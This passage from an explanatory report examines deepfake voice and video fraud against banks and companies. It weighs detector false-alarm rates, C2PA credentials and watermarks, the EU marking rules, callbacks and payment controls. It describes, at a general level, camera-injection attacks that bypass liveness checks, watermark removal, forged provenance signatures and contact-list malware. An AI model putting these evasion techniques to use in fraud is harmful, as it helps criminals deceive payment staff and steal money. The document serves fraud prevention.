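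In voice verification, a person's voice works like a password that many people say in public and cannot change. The check is designed to tell one speaker from another, not to tell a person from a clone of their voice. Tang and Groh expect that a bank system trained on recordings labelled only with speakers' names would probably accept clones, including some that listeners would hear as a different person. They infer this from how such systems learn and did not test a bank's system.

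The researchers suggest adding software that judges voices as people do, to catch clones that sound wrong to a listener. In their own data, listeners rejected 41% of clones, but also 31% of genuine recordings of the same speaker. If a bank's software copied those judgments, it would turn away nearly a third of real customers and still accept most clones. A more lenient cut-off would turn away fewer customers but also catch fewer clones.

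To open an account remotely, a customer usually submits a picture of an identity document and a selfie or short video. Software compares the two faces to establish identity. A liveness check then looks for evidence that the camera is recording a real person live. It may examine depth, skin texture and reflections, or ask the customer to turn their head. Asking the customer to move can expose a photograph or prerecorded video, but it is less useful against live face replacement, because the false face moves with the fraudster's own.

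The international standard for testing these checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers presentation attacks, in which someone puts a photograph, screen or mask in front of the camera. Testers measure how often the check accepts an attack and how often it rejects a real person. A product could pass every such test and still accept an injection attack, in which software replaces the camera's output with fake video, so there is no screen or mask to detect. To resist injection, the bank has to verify that the video came from a real camera on a device that nobody has tampered with, as well as examine the picture. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers how to test these defences.

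A product that resists masks may therefore still be fooled by injected video, so a bank should ask a supplier for results on both. The video benchmarks above are no substitute for these results, because they use speeches and social media clips rather than selfies from people opening accounts. Zeng and colleagues treat the use of deepfakes against customer identity checks as a separate class of attack on financial AI, and the face-swapped loan applications in Hong Kong show that criminals have tried it. Even if a product passes both kinds of test, an account may not be safe, because a real customer can pass every check and then hand the account to a launderer.

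### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 use a fake voice. Its software catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine calls, which is better than most of the detectors above managed on unfamiliar audio. The bank gets

- 100 × 0.95 = 95 true alerts
- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alerts

As in the earlier example of scanning model files, nearly all the alerts are false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094, or fewer than 1%, concern a fake voice. If staff spend five minutes on each alert, checking them all will take about 840 hours.

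In general, if p is the share of calls that are fake, s the share of fakes that the software catches and f the share of genuine calls that it flags, the chance that an alert is true is

s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

When fakes are rare, the share of alerts that are true depends much more on f, the share of genuine calls flagged, than on any further improvement in s, the share of fakes caught. Catching every fake would add only five true alerts. For half the alerts to be true, the software could flag only about one genuine call in 10,500. With an equal error rate of 1.20%, the best result above, it would catch 99 fakes and raise about 12,000 false alarms. With a rate of 27.65%, the best result on the social media clips, it would catch 72 fakes and raise about 276,000 false alarms.

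Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because software that never raised an alert would be right about 99.99% of these calls. Similarly, a program that called every image in *VendorBench-100* fake would score 79%, because 79 of the 100 test images are fake.

An alert raises the chance that a call is fake from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106, which is a good reason to check the caller but not to block the call. The absence of an alert is less reassuring than it seems, because a fraudster may be using a generator that the detector was not trained on, and the detector could catch far fewer than 95% of those fakes.

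The bank would get better results by screening only calls that could lead to a loss. Suppose 10,000 of the callers ask for a payment to a new account, and all 100 fakes are among them. The same software would produce 95 true alerts and 99 false ones. The bank could instead call back all 10,000 on numbers it already has on file. That would take about as much staff time as following up the 10,094 alerts from screening every call, and it would also cover human mimics and the five fakes the software missed.

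## Verifying the caller, the recording and the payment

Three kinds of check do not depend on recognising a fake voice. A clerk can call the finance director back, software can look for a record of where a recording came from, and a bank can set rules that hold or block a payment no matter who asked for it.

### Content Credentials and watermarks

Content Credentials are signed records of how someone made an image, video or sound recording. They follow an open specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, describe a process much like model signing:

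1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a manifest with details such as which tool made the file and whether anyone edited it.
2. It adds a hash of the content and signs the manifest.
3. The recipient's software checks the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, and hashes the content again to see whether it still matches.

As with a signed model, a successful check of a recording's credentials shows who signed the file and that its content has not changed since, but the signer could still have described it falsely. Many recordings have no credentials because adding them is optional, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them.

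A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound. Google DeepMind's SynthID slightly changes an image's pixels or a recording's frequencies, in a pattern that people do not notice but matching software can find. According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), such marks can survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots. However, Young and colleagues cite research in which deliberate attacks removed watermarks almost completely with little loss of image or sound quality.

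How well speech watermarks survive processing depends on the method. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that recent watermarks withstand ordinary sound processing but remain vulnerable to noise removal and to re-encoding by neural networks they were not trained to resist. *MARC* (2026) tested a watermark that the speech generator adds as it produces the sound. Software read 97% of the hidden bits correctly after MP3 compression, 99% after compression with Opus, a format common in internet calls, and 95% to 99% after re-encoding by six neural systems, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that a watermark could survive a call, but it would help only if the fraudster used a generator that adds one.

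Credentials and watermarks can also work together. If a website strips the manifest from a file, software can use an identification number in the watermark to find a stored copy. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints (approximate hashes that still match after small edits). Only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 required a valid manifest whose hash matched the file exactly.

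An AI watermark does not prove that a recording is false. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make one trivial edit to a real photograph. The tool correctly marks the result as AI-modified, and a simple detector then makes the whole picture look fake. A dishonest customer might try the same trick on a genuine recording of their own payment instructions.

### Why a missing mark proves almost nothing

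Suppose that a share c of genuine recordings still have valid credentials when they reach the bank, and that fakes never do. If a recording arrives without credentials, the odds that it is fake rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − c). The table starts from a chance of 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example of screening calls:

| Genuine recordings with credentials | Increase in the odds | Chance that a recording without them is fake |
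|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1 in 9,500 |
| 50% | 2 times | 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | 10 times | 1 in 1,001 |
| 99% | 100 times | 1 in 101 |

A missing credential is therefore a useful warning only when nearly all genuine recordings have one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) makes the same point and adds that this would require a fairly centralised system in which websites preserve the records and people do not try to defeat them. For now, Young and colleagues expect most files to have no credentials.

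A missing AI watermark does not show that a recording is genuine. Genuine recordings have no AI watermark, but a fake may also lack one if the fraudster removed it or used software that never added it.

### Whether a valid credential is reliable

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found serious weaknesses in the C2PA specification and in the software that checks credentials. They replaced the time stamp on a signed image without the software detecting the change. They were also able to change the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, because the specification lets manufacturers leave such data outside the part the signature protects.

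Another weakness is that keys can be stolen or misused. A researcher showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still marked the signature as valid, while another company's tool marked it as invalid. Neither tool indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, had described a similar attack and expected checking software to catch it once someone reported the stolen certificate. The Nikon case shows that this check can fail even after the manufacturer has acted. Young and colleagues also trust C2PA's certification programme more than do Golaszewski and colleagues, who object that it relies largely on companies' reports about their own products and does not examine their code.

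Credentials can also expire. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. American rules require firms to keep some financial records for 25 months, so credentials could expire while the records are still required. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures. Version 2.3 of the specification includes some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, does not address their remaining concerns.

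Signed recordings are more useful to a bank when it controls the software that makes them. For example, its app could sign a customer's selfie video at the moment of capture, which would make it harder to inject a deepfake in place of the camera's output. Young and colleagues warn that an ordinary device is not secure enough for this because its owner may be able to tamper with the signing. They recommend keeping the signing key in an isolated part of the device's hardware.

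### Live calls and the EU's marking rules

Content Credentials do not help a clerk on an ordinary phone call, because the line carries only sound, not the data attached to a file. A watermark could get through, but the clerk's phone system would need software to detect it, and many fraudsters would use generators that do not add one.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires most providers of generative AI to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to make a means of detection available. It has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market by that date had until December 2 to comply, according to *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The duty also covers companies outside the EU if people use the output inside it, according to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated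 content take effect* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. Media News' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026) reports that signatories promise to use at least two marking methods at once, such as signed metadata and a hidden watermark. They have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with one another.

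Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) confirm that the duty covers realistic speech in a particular person's voice and the replacement of faces in video. They are less clear about live calls. Content generated in real time and not recorded or passed on may be exempt if marking is not technically feasible and the people exposed to it know that AI is involved. The Commission's examples are video games and virtual reality. A fraudster's victim does not know that AI is involved, so a company that sells live voice conversion could not safely rely on this exemption.

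The guidelines also exempt customised voices that let people with disabilities communicate. A finance director who can no longer speak could therefore lawfully use an unmarked clone of their own voice.

The Commission wants standard detection tools that anyone can use, ideally on their own device. But Young and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to a detector can keep altering a file and testing it until the detector no longer finds the mark. They suggest safeguards such as several watermarks or separate keys.

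Even if everyone complied with the marking duty, the clerk would not know who is calling. The European Commission notes that the duty concerns how content was created, not who created it. A criminal can also use older or modified software that adds no mark, and a fine for failing to label a deepfake is unlikely to deter them.

### Calling back through a second channel

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a separate channel that the requester did not choose or supply. The real finance director knows whether they asked for a payment, so a clerk who reaches the real director can expose a false request however good the imitation was. This argument has three premises:

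- The second channel is independent, so a fraudster who controls the first does not control it too.
- The requester did not supply the number or address.
- The clerk is allowed to refuse payment until the check is complete.

The Fideuram fraud used a second channel, but it did not meet the first two premises, because the same group was behind both the WhatsApp message and the lawyer's confirming call. If the chairman had called the office of Intesa's chief executive on a number he already had, he would probably have discovered the fraud.

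Fideuram also shows a gap in the argument, because a callback to the deceived chairman could have met all three premises without stopping the payment. The callback has to go to the person who supposedly made the original decision, not to someone who passed it on. Similarly, the employees in the New York indictment could have called the lawyers' firms through their public switchboards, but it would have been better to call their own chief executives, who knew whether there was a deal.

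In July 2026, a callback exposed a fraud in the Indian city of Pune, but only after the first payment. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the chief financial officer of an Italian engineering company received a message on Microsoft Teams from an account with the chief executive's name and photograph. She transferred 5.6 million rupees to two accounts. The next morning, she received a second message requesting another 15 million. She became suspicious, phoned the chief executive and learned that the request was false.

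The call saved about 73% of the money the fraudsters had asked for. There is no report of a cloned voice or face, so the case does not show whether a callback works against a deepfake. It should, because a better imitation on Teams would not let the fraudsters answer the chief executive's phone.

The finance chief called only because she had become suspicious. A company would do better to require a call whenever a payment meets certain conditions, such as being large or going to a new recipient. Under such a rule, she would have had to call before the first transfer. A fixed rule also makes it easier to refuse a request, because an employee can follow it without accusing a senior colleague of being an impostor.

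### Which number to call

Fraudsters can make a false name or number appear on an incoming call. Calling the director back on their usual number normally defeats this, because the call goes to the director's own phone.

The phone number has to come from a record that the fraudster could not have changed. India's securities regulator, SEBI, warns in its *Caution to Regulated entities and listed companies* (2026) about malware that takes over a finance officer's device and saves the fraudster's number under the chief executive's name. An employee who then calls that contact will reach the fraudster. The bank should keep the numbers in a central directory, and an employee should confirm any change to an entry by calling the old number.

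The same malware can hijack a finance officer's WhatsApp account and send payment instructions from it. A colleague who receives them sees a real account with a real message history. Asking for confirmation in the same chat would be useless because the reply would come from the hijacked account.

Fraudsters may also try to move a conversation away from a channel that could expose them. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) lists it as a warning sign when someone claims repeated technical problems during a live identity check and asks to use another method. An employee can agree to change channels but should choose the new one.

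### Code words and signed calls

A code word that two colleagues agreed in person is quick to use and needs no equipment. It would have defeated the prepared video at Arup if the employee had asked for it. But a correct word shows only that the caller knows it, and a fraudster may have found it in old messages or tricked someone into saying it. Changing the word after each use reduces the damage from a leak, though colleagues then need a safe way to agree each new one. Like callbacks, code words work only if junior staff feel able to challenge a senior colleague.

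Phone companies can also sign calls. In the American system, known as STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs information about the number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. The highest of the system's three ratings means that the signing company knows its customer and has confirmed that the customer may use the number. The lowest means that the company can confirm little more than where the call entered the network, as is often the case with calls from abroad.

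A number with a good rating is less likely to be false, but the rating does not identify the person speaking. It also would not have helped much in the Fideuram, Arup and Pune cases, because the fraudsters made their requests through WhatsApp, video meetings or Teams, which do not depend on a phone company to vouch for a number.

A bank can get more protection by having the director sign the payment itself. The clerk enters the recipient and amount, and the director approves those details with a secret key on their own device. If anyone changes the details, the approval no longer matches. The clerk can then treat any voice or video as a request to start this process, not as permission to pay. EU payment rules already require a similar link between approval, recipient and amount when customers pay online. A thief who took over the device could still misuse the key, and a director who had been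 deceived, as Fideuram's chairman was, might sign willingly.

The same approach could extend to AI agents that request payments. The European Commission's guidelines say that agents dealing with people must disclose who they are acting for. The guidelines also suggest using digital identity wallets to store signed statements of an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do.

### Approvals, limits and delays

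Payment controls can stop a fraud even when every employee believes the caller. According to the New York indictment, an investment bank's back office stopped the $2.85 million transfer that an employee had authorised. Biometric Update presents the case as evidence for independent financial controls.

The case is good evidence that a later check can correct an earlier mistake, but nobody has said publicly why the back office stopped the transfer. The reason may have been a limit, a second approval, an unusual recipient or an alert colleague, so the case does not show which control a bank should copy. Other alleged victims, including a bank and a mutual fund company, lost money even though they probably had controls too.

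Requiring two people to approve a large payment helps most when they check it separately. Suppose a fraudster has a 20% chance of deceiving any one approver. If each investigates independently, the chance of deceiving both is 20% × 20%, or 4%. If the second approver trusts the first and accepts 90% of the frauds that the first accepts, the chance is 18%, only slightly lower than the 20% with one approver. The second approver should therefore contact the supposed originator directly, without relying on the first approver's account of the call.

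Payment limits should apply to totals as well as to single transfers. Arup's 15 transfers averaged about HK$13 million each, so a limit of HK$20 million per transfer could have let many or all of them through. A weekly limit on the total sent to new accounts would have been much harder to avoid by splitting the money.

Delaying a payment gives people time to notice a fraud. If the Pune company had held first payments to new accounts for two working days, the first 5.6 million rupees would probably still have been in its account when the finance chief made her call. But a delay helps only if somebody uses it to check the payment. The Arup employee discovered the fraud days after the payments, so a short delay alone might not have helped.

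### Matching the name to the account

Since October 9, 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to check a recipient's name before a customer authorises a transfer in euros. The customer enters a name and an account number, and the customer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the two match. The result may be a match, a close match, no match or a notice that the check wasn't possible. The service is free and covers both ordinary and instant transfers. Customers can still go ahead after a warning, and companies can opt out when they submit many payments together.

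This check works well against a fraudster who poses as a known supplier and claims to have changed banks. The employee enters the supplier's name, but the new account belongs to someone else, so the check should produce a warning.

The name check is much weaker against an invented takeover. The impostor can give the employee the account holder's real name and say that this company is handling the deal. In the Israeli email fraud described earlier, employees believed they were paying a new "clearing firm". If they entered the name on the firm's account, the check would report a match, because it tests only whether the name and account belong together, not whether the company should pay that account. The requirement also doesn't apply to banks in China and Hong Kong, where most of Fideuram's money went.

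### What the controls cost

There is little public evidence on how much deepfake fraud any of these controls prevents, so their benefits are harder to estimate than their costs. Individual cases show how a control can work, but companies seldom publish how many attempts they stop, and a fraudster who gives up at the first callback may leave no record.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 first payments to new accounts each year, averaging €100,000. It holds each one for a day and spends ten minutes on a callback. At 4% annual interest, a one-day delay costs about €11 per payment, or €110,000 a year. The calls take about 1,670 hours a year, which costs €83,000 at €50 an hour. The two controls would pay for themselves if they prevented one €3 million theft every 15 years.

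This leaves out some drawbacks that are harder to measure. A late payment can annoy a supplier or cause a deal to collapse, and staff who make thousands of routine calls may stop paying attention. A company could reduce these problems by exempting small payments and providing a faster route for urgent ones. The faster route should require more approval than the normal one, because fraudsters nearly always say a payment is urgent.

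### What regulators tell banks to do

FinCEN's November 2024 alert, the best-known American guidance, is of limited use to a payments clerk because it deals mainly with criminals who use AI-generated identity documents to open accounts. It recommends live audio or video checks and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code or security key. The alert mentions executive impersonation but gives no instructions on callbacks or payment approvals.

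The alert is more useful to the banks that receive stolen money. Its nine warning signs include a customer who uses outside webcam software during a live check, a photograph that matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces, and a new account with many rapid transactions. FinCEN says criminals have opened accounts with identities that banks suspect were AI-generated, then used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. A bank that catches such an account may prevent thefts from companies that are not its customers. FinCEN also asks banks to include the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in suspicious activity reports, which should make related cases easier to find.

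At about the same time, New York State's financial regulator issued guidance on managing AI-related risks, according to Arnold & Porter's *FinCEN Issues Alert on the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence Deepfakes* (2024).

Indian authorities have given more direct advice about payments. Tribune's *‘Boss Scam’ alert* (2026) reports that the Home Ministry warned in June 2026 of criminals who pose as regulators to get into executives' devices and WhatsApp accounts. On July 17, four days after the first payment in Pune, SEBI told listed companies and the firms it regulates to confirm requests by calling senior staff, and not to transfer money solely because of instructions on social media. It also advised them to log out of unused WhatsApp sessions on computers and to check with the sender before installing a program.

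This is sensible advice, but it does not specify which number to call, although the same notice describes how malware can alter a contact list. It also omits second approvals and delays, which would still protect a company if the callback reached a fraudster.

### Who bears the loss

The company that sends the money usually bears the loss. EU payment law generally entitles customers to a refund for payments they did not authorise. In these frauds, an employee with the power to approve payments is tricked into approving one, so the bank can normally treat it as authorised. Under American law on business wire transfers, liability also depends largely on whether the customer authorised the payment or the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure.

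Under the Instant Payments Regulation, a bank that fails to carry out the name check properly must refund the customer if the money goes to the wrong account as a result. A customer who ignores a clear warning from the bank will usually have no such claim, so a finance department that routinely dismisses these warnings may lose its best argument for a refund.

Britain gives some victims more protection. Since October 2024, its rules have required payment firms to reimburse people who were tricked into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 per claim in most cases. The rules also cover very small businesses and charities, but not larger companies or payments abroad, so they would not have covered frauds like those against Arup and Fideuram.

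The British rules split the cost equally between the sending and receiving firms, which gives the receiving bank a financial reason to look for accounts that criminals opened with false identities. The receiving bank has less reason to look for them where the paying company bears the whole loss.
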